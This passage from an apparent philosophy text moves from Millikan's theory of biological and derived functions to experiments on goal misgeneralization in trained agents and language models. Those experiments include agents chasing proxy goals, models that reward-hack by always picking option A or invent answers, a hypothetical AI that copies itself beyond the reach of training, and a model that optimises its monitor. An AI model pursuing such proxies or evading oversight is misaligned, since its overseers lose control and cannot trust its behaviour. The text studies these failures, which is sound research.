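Millikan returns to addition only briefly. No one's ancestors reproduced because they could add 68 and 57, but she argues that people have a limited number of inborn mechanisms for learning and forming concepts, each with its own functions, and that what you mean by "plus" results from applying them to the arithmetic lessons you had. *Response to Kripke* (2020), another course handout, notes that she leaves it to psychology to explain how this makes us mean plus and not quus. In a footnote she adds that if we all meant quus, "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would be the right way to say so. That is a good reason not to worry that we have been misdescribing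 ourselves, but it does not identify anything in our history that favours addition.

Millikan's argument is therefore more convincing for hoverflies than for the problem she designed it to solve. We can state the ordinary rule for the fly, explain how following it led to matings and show that the exemption contributed nothing, but nobody can yet do the same for "plus".

### When both rules are natural

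The surplus test can exclude the quoverfly rule because that rule contains a clause that played no part in the hoverflies' past success. The test is much less useful when neither of two competing rules has such a clause.

Millikan's example assumes that females have always cruised at about 8 metres per second. Suppose a new strain appears that cruises at 0.4. One of these females comes within 0.7 metres of a male, and her image is 60 degrees to his right and drifting right at 20 degrees per second. The proximal rule gives 60 − 2 − 180 = −122, so he turns 122 degrees to the left and accelerates almost directly away from her. She would need nearly two seconds to reach the place he has just left.

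The fly has followed the proximal rule exactly and broken the distal one. Both rules fit every past success in this imaginary history, both help explain those successes, and neither has an unnecessary part we could drop. Millikan doesn't have to choose between them, because on her account both are purposes of the fly. The proximal rule ranks below the distal one, since the turn is a means to catching females. She says explicitly that an animal can have a purpose that, in its actual circumstances, does nothing for the end it was meant to serve. But the two rules still require different things of the fly in this case.

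The ranking also may not settle what he represents. Whether a frog's brain state is about flies or black dots is another dispute between natural candidates, which the surplus test was not designed to resolve. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* assesses Millikan's own answer to that problem and defends a different one.

Real hoverflies probably cope better than the imaginary male. Thyselius and colleagues point out that females of this group often fly much more slowly than the targets that males chased in the field. In their experiments, males flew towards slow beads, approaching quickly and then following close behind at roughly the bead's speed. A male that always applied the turning rule could hardly have done this. Past males may well have met many slow females, in which case selection could have favoured a more flexible rule.

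The slow female and the gap at 505 degrees per second are both new in these examples, but they differ in whether all the Normal conditions for catching females by this turn are present. In the gap, the female flies at the usual speed and the male detects her at the usual distance. Every condition that made the turn work is present, so turning by the rule would catch her, and the proximal and distal rules require the same thing. With the slow female, one of those conditions is missing, and the two rules send him in opposite directions.

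## How old functions give rise to new ones

A male hoverfly follows the same turning rule all his life, but many other animals learn, sometimes about things their ancestors never met. A circus poodle can learn to ride a bicycle, and people have thoughts about traffic lights. Bicycles and traffic lights are too recent for selection to have favoured the cycling or the thoughts, but it could have favoured mechanisms that produce different things in different circumstances. Millikan argues that the products of such a mechanism have functions of their own, even the first time they appear.

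### Functions that depend on circumstances

Millikan's standard example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. She supposes that selection favoured it for making the skin match whatever the chameleon was sitting on, which hid the animal from predators. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, so the example is a simplification.

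The chameleon's color-changing mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background, not of producing a specific color such as brown or green. Millikan calls this a relational proper function. Suppose the chameleon climbs onto something in a shade of yellow that no chameleon has ever sat on. While it stays there, the mechanism has the function of turning the skin that shade. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function, meaning the relational function as it applies in one circumstance. ("Adapted" here doesn't refer to evolutionary adaptation.) The yellow skin then has a derived proper function, which is to hide the chameleon. The skin gets this function from the mechanism that produced it, so it has the function even if no earlier chameleon's skin was that shade.

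Roloff states the conditions for this exactly. A product P has the derived proper function of bringing about an effect E if:

1. The mechanism that produced P has both producing such things and bringing about E as proper functions.
2. The mechanism brings about E by first producing something like P.
3. The mechanism produced P in a way that at least approximates the Normal explanation of how it produces such things.

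The third condition requires only an approximation because, as Millikan points out, mechanisms sometimes work in poor conditions. A faint sheet from a copier low on toner, for example, still has its function. Roloff adds that if only fully Normal production counted, there could be no false beliefs, since a belief-forming mechanism that works in a fully Normal way produces true ones. Millikan doesn't define how close the approximation must be, so it may be unclear whether some very badly made products have functions under the theory.

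It is debatable how new these functions are. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, considers an adding machine that returns 237 one time and 257,000 the next. It does the same thing both times, which is to add the numbers entered. She thinks the functions of the yellow skin and the violinist's calluses likewise look new only because we have described them narrowly. Roloff uses this point to answer the philosopher Capraru, who objected in 2024 that Millikan's theory is disunified because some functions come from natural selection and others from the activity of a mechanism. On Roloff's reading, a derived function is the relational function behind it, described with the particular circumstance filled in, and both depend on the same selection history.

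Millikan's rule is to describe a trait's function in the most general terms that explain how the trait works. She takes an example from Elliott Sober, in which fruit flies live through many generations of heat stress and evolve thicker skins. Sober and Millikan both say that the skins are for insulation, not just for keeping out heat, because they work by slowing the flow of heat and would protect a fly from cold in the same way. If a fly from this lineage then meets cold for the first time, its skin already has the function of insulating it.

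This reasoning requires the trait to work in a general way. Millikan mentions in a footnote that the adding machine might instead look up every answer in an enormous chart. Then no general principle would explain how it gets each sum right, and we could presumably infer nothing from its past successes about a sum missing from the chart. For the imaginary hoverfly with a blind spot, however, a general mechanism does explain his ancestors' catches at all the other speeds.

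### The rat that ate soap

If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it later refuses any food that tastes the same. It doesn't refuse food that only looks the same or turns up in the same place. It also doesn't avoid the nesting material it was carrying or the territory it was exploring just before it fell ill. Drawing on studies by John Garcia, Millikan concludes that rats have a specialised mechanism for following the rule "if illness follows eating a substance, don't eat anything with that taste again". Following this proximal rule serves the distal rule of not eating poisonous substances.

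Suppose a rat eats some soap and then falls ill. The general rule, together with what has just happened to this rat, implies that it should not eat anything that tastes like soap. Avoiding that taste is therefore now one of the rat's biological purposes. The rat acquires this purpose immediately, even if no rat before it has ever fallen ill after eating soap. Unlike the hoverfly, the rat has to undergo a lasting change in its nervous system to follow its rule, but Millikan thinks this doesn't affect the rule's status.

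Other animals acquire purposes by observation rather than through painful experience. Baby sea otters learn what to eat from their mothers, and some mothers eat sea urchins while others eat abalones. The same inherited mechanism therefore gives different babies dispositions with different functions.

| **Animal** | **What the inherited mechanism is for** | **What this individual meets** | **What the new item is for** |
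|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Matching the skin to the background, and so hiding the animal | A new shade of yellow | The yellow skin is for hiding it there |
| Baby sea otter | Getting the baby to eat what its mother eats | A mother that eats sea urchins | The learned disposition is for collecting and eating sea urchins |
| Rat | Stopping the rat from eating anything that tastes like a food it ate before an illness | Illness after eating soap | The learned aversion is for keeping it from eating soap |

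Millikan then supposes that the soap was harmless and the rat was ill from an infection. The proximal rule requires only that illness follow the meal, so the rat still acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, although avoiding it will not protect the rat from poison. If the same thing happened with corn in a place with little else to eat, the rat would acquire a biological purpose that could starve it.

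Nothing in this rat is malfunctioning, but a Normal condition for the distal rule is missing, because past rats avoided poison in this way only when the food had made them ill. One might object that the mechanism is for avoiding whatever caused the illness, so this rat has no purpose of avoiding soap. Millikan would reply that the rat has both purposes, as the hoverfly does, and that here the means doesn't achieve the end. This seems a reasonable description, but it implies that when we learn an animal has a derived function, we can't conclude that performing it does the animal any good, or even that it serves the older function from which it came.

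Derived functions need not be natural in the everyday sense either. The poodle on the bicycle is using the same abilities that dogs have always used to learn how to get their dinner, so Millikan counts balancing on the bicycle as one of the dog's biological purposes. She thinks making the audience laugh is only an accidental effect. This view would be harder to defend if the trainer fed the dog only when people laughed.

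### Thoughts about traffic lights

Teleosemantic theories, which explain what a mental state represents by past selection, work well enough for an owl that detects voles, since owls have hunted voles for a long time. But people also think about traffic lights, microwave ovens and television celebrities. Garson and Papineau call the difficulty of explaining such thoughts the problem of novel contents.

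Millikan answers that we inherit general mechanisms for forming concepts and beliefs, and that our new concepts and beliefs have derived functions. Roloff gives the example of someone who hears about democracy for the first time. People may have a mechanism whose relational function is to produce a concept of whatever they have just encountered, so that they can collect and store information about it. The new concept would then have the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracy. A concept of traffic lights could arise in the same way.

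Garson objected in a 2019 book that derived functions can account for only limited novelty. By changing the angle of her dance, a bee can indicate a place that no bee has indicated before, but the dance is always about nectar, and no variation on it could be about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limit of bee dances, not of derived functions, because a mechanism for forming concepts could respond to almost anything. That is correct, but the answer to Garson then depends on whether people have such a mechanism and what exactly it is for. We can state the rat's rule in one sentence and test it, but nobody has yet done this for concepts, and Roloff claims only that such mechanisms are plausible.

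Kingsbury, who defends Millikan's theory, thinks derived functions solve only part of the problem. She imagines being the first person to believe that play-dough is stuck to her computer mouse. The belief has the derived function of taking part in reasoning that helps satisfy her desires. But her other beliefs have the same function, so that function doesn't explain why this one is about play-dough.

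The rest of Millikan's answer is that beliefs form a system, as bee dances do. If we replace one concept in a belief with another, its truth conditions change in a regular way. Past beliefs helped people because they corresponded to the world according to some rule, and that rule also covers combinations of concepts that nobody has yet believed. Kripke's sceptic could propose a different rule that fits every past belief and differs from the ordinary one only for play-dough on computer mice. To exclude that rule, Millikan needs her earlier argument that an exemption which never helped anyone is not part of the explanation of why past beliefs helped, because derived functions extend a general rule to new cases without determining which rule is right.

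### Selection among synapses

Garson and Papineau look for new functions in learning. In their model of the rat among edible red things and inedible blue ones, S1 is the connection, or synapse, from the "red" neuron, and S2 is the one from the "blue" neuron. Feeding brings a reward only when S1 causes it, so the brain keeps S1 and eliminates S2.

They define a trait's function, roughly, as the effect that contributed in the past to the trait's differential reproduction *or* its differential persistence, which means lasting longer than its rivals. S1 outlasted S2 because it caused feeding, so causing feeding is its function. S1's activity can then represent something edible (or, on Neander's view, something red) in a place new to the rat.

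Real learning involves many more cells, but Garson and Papineau say that the account also works for long pathways and for groups of synapses that the brain strengthens together. As evidence that something like this happens, they cite research on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Rats will vigorously stimulate their own brains when this activates dopamine neurons in part of the midbrain. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons signal unexpected rewards. Garson and Papineau consider it plausible, though less clearly understood, that the dopamine they release strengthens just those synapses that were involved in the rewarded behaviour. This research bears on whether the brain selects synapses, and a philosopher could accept it and still deny that such selection creates functions.

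Kingsbury (2008) had already raised that doubt in *Learning and Selection*, which adopts a definition of selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment. A pigeon's learning to peck a button for food may fit this definition, if we can count later pecks as copies of earlier ones. But when a brain keeps one structure and discards another, nothing has reproduced. Kingsbury calls this sorting, and compares it to waves wearing away the rocks on a beach. The hard rocks last longest because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness is *for* surviving the waves.

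She uses the example of a gardener who wants better tomatoes to show how awkward the requirement of copying can be. The gardener tries adding acid to the soil, then acid and nutrients, modifying each hypothesis that does fairly well to produce a new one. Eventually one works, and the gardener believes it. That hypothesis has no descendants, because the gardener no longer has any reason to modify it. If reproduction is the measure of success, the best hypothesis does no better than the ones the gardener abandoned.

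Garson and Papineau agree that synapses don't reproduce. A successful neuron may form more synapses, but they compare this to a woman whose first child brings her so much joy that she has another. The first child helps to cause the second, but the second isn't a copy of the first. They reply that differential persistence is enough for a function, without copying, and they consider it arbitrary to attribute functions only to things that reproduce. This is persuasive for S1, since what it did explains why it is still there, and that was the original reason for attributing functions to hearts and stripes.

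The same could be said of the rocks, though, so they need some other way to exclude them. They offer two:

- **Competition.** Selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's chances. Synapses compete, whereas the rate at which one rock wears away makes no difference to the others.
- **Accumulation.** Selection can build on its own results. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre that wins a site in the brain can grow new branches and form new connections there. Rocks that outlast other rocks don't go on to be part of any further selection.

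Garson and Papineau don't insist on accumulation, because the dark wings of the peppered moth may have spread in a single step and many people would still say that they are for camouflage. Their account therefore depends mostly on competition. But when stones on a beach knock together, a hard one can presumably grind down a softer one, and Garson and Papineau would have to explain why that isn't the right kind of effect. Roloff also thinks the hardest thing to show about selection in the brain is that it acts within a clearly bounded population.

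### What the two accounts require of a new situation

Learning from rewards can't explain every new thought. Kingsbury points out that someone can learn that Paris is the capital of France from a single sentence in a book, without considering another city or getting any benefit from the knowledge. People could learn what a red traffic light means in the same way. Garson and Papineau accept that some learning involves no selection of the kind they describe. When a dog hears a bell before each meal, a connection forms because two groups of neurons have been active together, whatever effects the connection has. They say the connection has a derived function, which they explain using Millikan's account.

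Garson and Papineau need derived functions anyway, so what does synapse selection add? They concede that both accounts will usually give the same functions, because every familiar process like synapse selection is itself a product of evolution. They propose addiction as an exception. Alcohol, nicotine and some other drugs raise dopamine without any biologically useful reward, and so strengthen the behaviour that led to taking them. Garson and Papineau say that this behaviour now has the function of getting the drug, although producing such behaviour was not a function of the evolved system.

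Roloff answers that drug-seeking does have a derived function. The dopamine strengthens the synapses in the usual way and only its source is abNormal, so on this view the process is close enough to the Normal one. If so, drug-seeking resembles the rat's aversion to harmless soap, because in both cases an inherited mechanism has responded to its usual signal without the thing that made the signal useful. Nobody has specified how close the process must be to the Normal one, so addiction doesn't clearly favour either side.

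The accounts differ more clearly about when a new function begins. On Millikan's account, the rat's aversion is for avoiding soap before the rat has refused any, because the function comes from the mechanism that produced the aversion. The account requires the old mechanism to still work in the new situation, at least roughly as it did before, and to have something there to respond to, but its product need not have succeeded even once. On Garson and Papineau's account, S1 has no function of its own until it has caused some feeding and outlasted its rival for that reason. A new function therefore requires fresh feedback, so that what a synapse does in the new situation affects whether it lasts.

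Suppose someone moves their rat to a place where the red things are inedible and the blue ones are food. Until the rat tries something, S1 still has its old function but will fail to perform it there. If the rat's brain can still form new connections, a few unrewarded bites may be enough to replace S1 with a connection that has a different history.

Goldstein and Levinstein tie the function of a particular setting of a language model's weights to that setting's role in reducing the loss during training. This is closer to synapse selection than to the chameleon. An agent that keeps learning after a distribution shift could acquire new functions from fresh feedback. With frozen weights, it could do so only if training had already given it a general mechanism that still works in the new setting.

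## Experiments in which trained agents pursue the wrong goal

The behavior of an agent with frozen weights in a new setting depends on what it learned in training. It may have learned a goal that fitted every past case but wasn't the one the engineers wanted. In 2021 a group of researchers set out to produce such agents. They trained agents in simple video games where two things always went together, then separated the two and watched which one the agents pursued.

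### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward there, because it appears to optimise a different reward from the one it was trained on. To make "appears" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is a device that gives fixed responses and pursues nothing.

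p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

In the first line, η_agt(R) is the probability we give to reward R before seeing the path, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would take path τ. People often set p_agt(τ | R) proportional to e to the power R(τ), so each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The second line contains the corresponding probabilities for devices.

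On this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the paths it takes there, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). The rewards that best fit the path according to Bayes' rule are then the candidates for the behavioural goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote rules that generated four kinds of path rather than training an agent, so they knew the correct verdicts in advance. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

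| **Path** | **−log p_agt** | **−log p_dev** | **Probability of an agent** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from a new starting point, unless they happen to cross a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

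The second path is goal misgeneralization and the third is a failure of capability. The method distinguishes them but is hard to apply to anything bigger. Langosco and colleagues admit that it is generally difficult to choose sensible prior probabilities for the rewards, and that the calculations soon become intractable. For their video-game agents, they instead proposed a goal that would explain the behavior they saw. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward.

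Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without mentioning rewards or devices, so that their definition covers any learning system. They need two other notions:

- A model is **capable** of a task in a setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch.
- Its behaviour is **consistent with a goal** in a setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, with no tuning.

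Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new setting, the model can do what the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that is consistent with some other goal instead.

In their flight-booking example, an assistant scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13, so she took the best one. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 give them 9, 1 and 3, which leads to the same choice, and they also fit the other choice in the assistant's training data. An assistant that has learned these weights will pay extra to fly at night when it has several non-stop flights to choose from. It is capable of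 booking what Alice wants, because changing its weights would correct the mistake. No weights would make it choose the shortest journey, so if she had wanted that, the failure would be one of capability.

The definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a fault removed the coin from a game-playing agent's visual input, and the agent ran skilfully to the far end of the level without collecting it. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent's path is goal-directed and its reward is low. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, since no quick tuning could help the agent find a coin it can't see. Their classification seems better, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes robust capability in its formal definition.

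Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" very broadly. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally, and they allow its behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once. In one of their examples, an image classifier was deliberately trained only on wolves photographed in snow, and then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They say we can interpret this as pursuing the goal of detecting snow. Butlin thinks AlexNet has no goals because its outputs don't affect what it sees next, so he would presumably say that this classifier has none either, even though it misgeneralizes a goal in Shah and colleagues' sense.

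Both definitions exclude cases where the system just stops working. Shah and colleagues trained one agent to find its way around a three-dimensional world, and it got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down. This failure is more like that of a glow-worm stunned by street lighting than that of an insect that lays its eggs on a road. Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system scores highly by doing it. A system that misgeneralizes its goal would score badly on the training reward in the new setting.

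### The coin, the cheese and the keys

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

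The variety of levels had not prevented this, because everything varied except the coin's position. Even a little variety in that position during training makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues describe the agents' goal as moving right, though other descriptions might also fit the agents' behavior.

An experiment in a maze had a similar result. The agent was a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

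In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. They then gave it mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

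It is less clear that anything went wrong when the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In CoinRun, the coin was still in the level, and the training reward plainly favoured getting it. In this experiment, the agent had always found the yellow colour and the line shape together during training, so the reward never favoured one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. The reward doesn't specify that goal, so it has to come from the designers' intentions.

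The preference for colour is not a general law either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, including objects in a colour and shapes that no agent had met in training. One might expect erratic choices, since training had never asked the agents to choose between two such objects. Brown and Young instead gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

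P(agent prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the scores are equal. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they could predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter with 89.73 per cent accuracy. An agent's choices outside training were therefore fairly orderly, much as an insect's preference for roads is.

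Most of these agents were trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. They kept some preference for the first object's features after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could considerably change an agent's final preferences. So an engineer who knows only what an agent was most recently rewarded for may wrongly predict what it will choose.

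In the keys-and-chests game, the two candidate goals, collecting keys and opening chests, differed even in training. The agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and nearly always worth fetching. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen, where the game displayed the keys it already had.

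They suggest that keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured leaving descendants, although people tend to care more about food and love. However, an agent could also score poorly in this game because it lacks skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a check for this in later versions of the maze and the key game. In the test levels of its key game, the agent could reach at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had more than it could use. When rewards fell, the agents carried more keys, which suggests that they could still navigate and were using this ability to collect keys.

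### Why a score for coins needs a baseline

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right, as in the original experiment, and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. An agent that runs to the right will get some coins by accident, because the coin is sometimes in its way. Out of context, though, this success rate looks like that of an agent that wants the coin but often fails to get it, or wants it only weakly.

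They compared it with a program that ignored coins and everything else. The program moved right, jumped right or moved down and right at random, and it got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The trained agent's advantage was therefore only 3.63 percentage points. Over so many levels, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't have to come from any interest in coins. The program ran into monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this explanation plausible. They also watched the agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

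Another agent, which they trained with a different method, would turn back for a coin but still scored only 71.70 per cent. The useful part of the scale therefore seems to run from the mid-fifties to somewhere above 70, and the standard agent is close to the bottom of that range.

Using the same agent as the baseline avoids the problem of the clumsy program. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with another training algorithm and a network that had a memory. They tested the trained agent on levels where the coin was visible and on levels where it was invisible. Its rewards were nearly identical, so seeing the coin made almost no difference to whether the agent got it. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters can't explain this result, because the same agent played both times.

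Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, but their result was slightly less clear-cut. Agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not detect coins would have. Some of their agents may therefore have had a weak tendency to go for the coin, which the description "it moves right" leaves out.

### Agents that bring about their own new situation

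In the experiments described so far, the researchers created the new situation by moving the coin or changing the objects. Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can also get into a new situation on its own, by running for longer or by doing well at its task.

Their Monster Gridworld is a board of 14 by 14 squares with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster, and the agent loses no points. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples.

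Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which there were almost always monsters left. They then let these agents play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 200-step episodes collected fewer shields and more apples.

The feedback in training did distinguish between the goals. The short-episode agents had sometimes scored by eating apples and had never scored by picking up a shield. But always preferring shields did well enough in 25 steps that training hadn't eliminated it. The agents hadn't learned it completely either, since their behaviour without monsters fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. A trained agent's behavioural goal can be a mixture like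 this, which a label such as "collects shields" doesn't capture.

Tree Gridworld goes further, because its agent never stops learning. The world is a grid of 10 by 10 squares with ten trees, and the agent gets one point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow, but they grow more slowly when there are fewer of them. If n trees are standing, and n is less than 10, the probability of a new one is

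r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(11))

with r_max = 0.3 and r_min = one in a million. That makes about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to hold back when trees are scarce.

To follow what the agent was learning, Shah and colleagues measured its "affinity" for trees with different numbers of trees in the world. An affinity of 0 means that it chops no more than an agent moving at random, and 1 means that it chops as greedily as possible. The history went as follows:

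1. The agent starts by moving at random and rarely hits a tree, so there are usually ten standing.
2. It learns to chop, and its reward climbs to a peak. By this time it goes after trees even when only one, two or three are left.
3. In most copies of the world it cuts down the last tree. A long period of almost no reward follows.
4. It learns to leave trees alone when there are three or fewer. The trees grow back, and so does the reward.
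5. Eventually it ignores trees unless there are seven or more, and the world usually has between six and nine.

Up to the peak, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increased its reward. Its experience fitted "chop as fast as you can" and "chop sustainably" equally well until its own growing skill made the two goals require different behavior. The spider mites that came to prefer the worse plant through adaptation are a similar case, because the change that made their old preference harmful also came from the population itself.

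This agent's training and testing were never separate, and it got the right answer in the end, so one could object that it merely hadn't finished learning. Shah and colleagues reply that at any moment we can treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training and what it does next as the test. On that view, the agent at the peak had received correct feedback, pursued an unintended goal with some skill, and did badly.

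Its recovery depended on continued learning and on an environment that still provided rewards to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered, because nothing it did could earn a reward again. Continued learning can correct a mistaken goal only if the mistake leaves the source of feedback intact. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the same experiments, describes a more serious hypothetical case in which an AI system runs a copy of itself on a server where training can't reach it.

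### When the correction is in front of the agent

An agent can still take in information after its weights are frozen. Shah and colleagues give a striking example, an agent that another team had built to learn by watching others. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone.

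Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the partner around the obstacles, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It also received its past reward as an input, so it had enough information to work out that the partner was misleading it. But no partner in training had ever been wrong, and the agent had apparently not learned to stop following a partner after repeated penalties. Nobody had designed the agent to fail in this way, so this experiment is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise by itself.

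A language model can do something similar without further training. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher received a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for each unknown before giving the answer. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked, "What's 6?"

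Shah and colleagues attribute to Gopher the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. All ten examples fitted this goal and the goal of asking only about unknowns equally well, although the written instruction favoured the second. The attributed goal is rather minimal, and one could just as well say that Gopher had copied the pattern of a question followed by an answer. Their definition covers both descriptions because it depends only on what the behaviour is consistent with.

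It can also be hard to know whether the feedback in training was correct. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that the model had seen mostly innocent questions in fine-tuning, so that giving an informative answer had always been right. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness above the other two aims, and they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this happened. If it did, the feedback was at fault, and this is not an example of goal misgeneralization.

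### Language models trained with correct rewards

More recent experiments train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, which makes it easier to be sure the rewards were right. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

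The researchers then tested the models on problems that were unanswerable, some because a necessary fact had been removed. Before training, the models had refused at least some of these. Afterwards, three of the four refused 1 per cent or fewer of the altered competition problems and the fourth refused 2 per cent, making up answers instead. The effect also appeared on questions of fact, such as where all the aliens are.

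This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization well, though Shi and colleagues don't use the term. Throughout training, answering every question earned the same reward as answering only the questions that have answers, and the models kept their skill at maths. Three of the four could also learn to refuse again once the training data included some unanswerable problems, so they seem to have been capable of refusing.

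Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the experiment closest to CoinRun, reported in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models of several sizes from three families. For one set of models, the correct answer was always option A. The other set had the same questions with the options shuffled. Every reward was correct in both cases. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

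After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent right and chose A a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A about 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 per cent right to 31 per cent. Some larger Qwen models still answered well after the same biased training, so the history of rewards didn't by itself determine which of the two policies a model would learn. Size alone didn't determine it either, since the Llama model was bigger than one of these Qwen models.

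The models also wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so Mishra and colleagues could check it directly for the lost ability. In one problem, the model had to find how much more an 11-dollar juice box cost than a 9-dollar one. It worked out that the difference was 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose A. Cases like this made up 19 per cent of one model's answers on a strict check for the correct number in the reasoning, and 66 per cent when another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The true figure is uncertain, but both estimates are far above the same model's rate after training on shuffled options.

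Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between two careers, killing people for money and honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when the two options were swapped. The swap shows that this model was responding to the position of the options and not their content. From the first result alone, someone might have concluded that the training had given the model murderous values. This was a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose killing in either position.

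"Choose A" counts as a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model's behaviour is consistent with the task of choosing A and its correct reasoning shows that it could do the intended task. It may not count under Langosco and colleagues' definition. A system that always gives the same response is about as simple as a device can be, so its behaviour might well be better explained as a device's than as an agent's. CoinRun agents are easier to see as pursuing a goal, since they reach the end of the level by a different route each time.

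OpenAI describes a model that may learn to do whatever its grader rewards, where the grader could be the reward model in training or a monitor in deployment. This proxy would be harder to separate from the intended goal by shuffling parts of the environment, because the model would behave exactly as its designers wanted as long as the grader was right.

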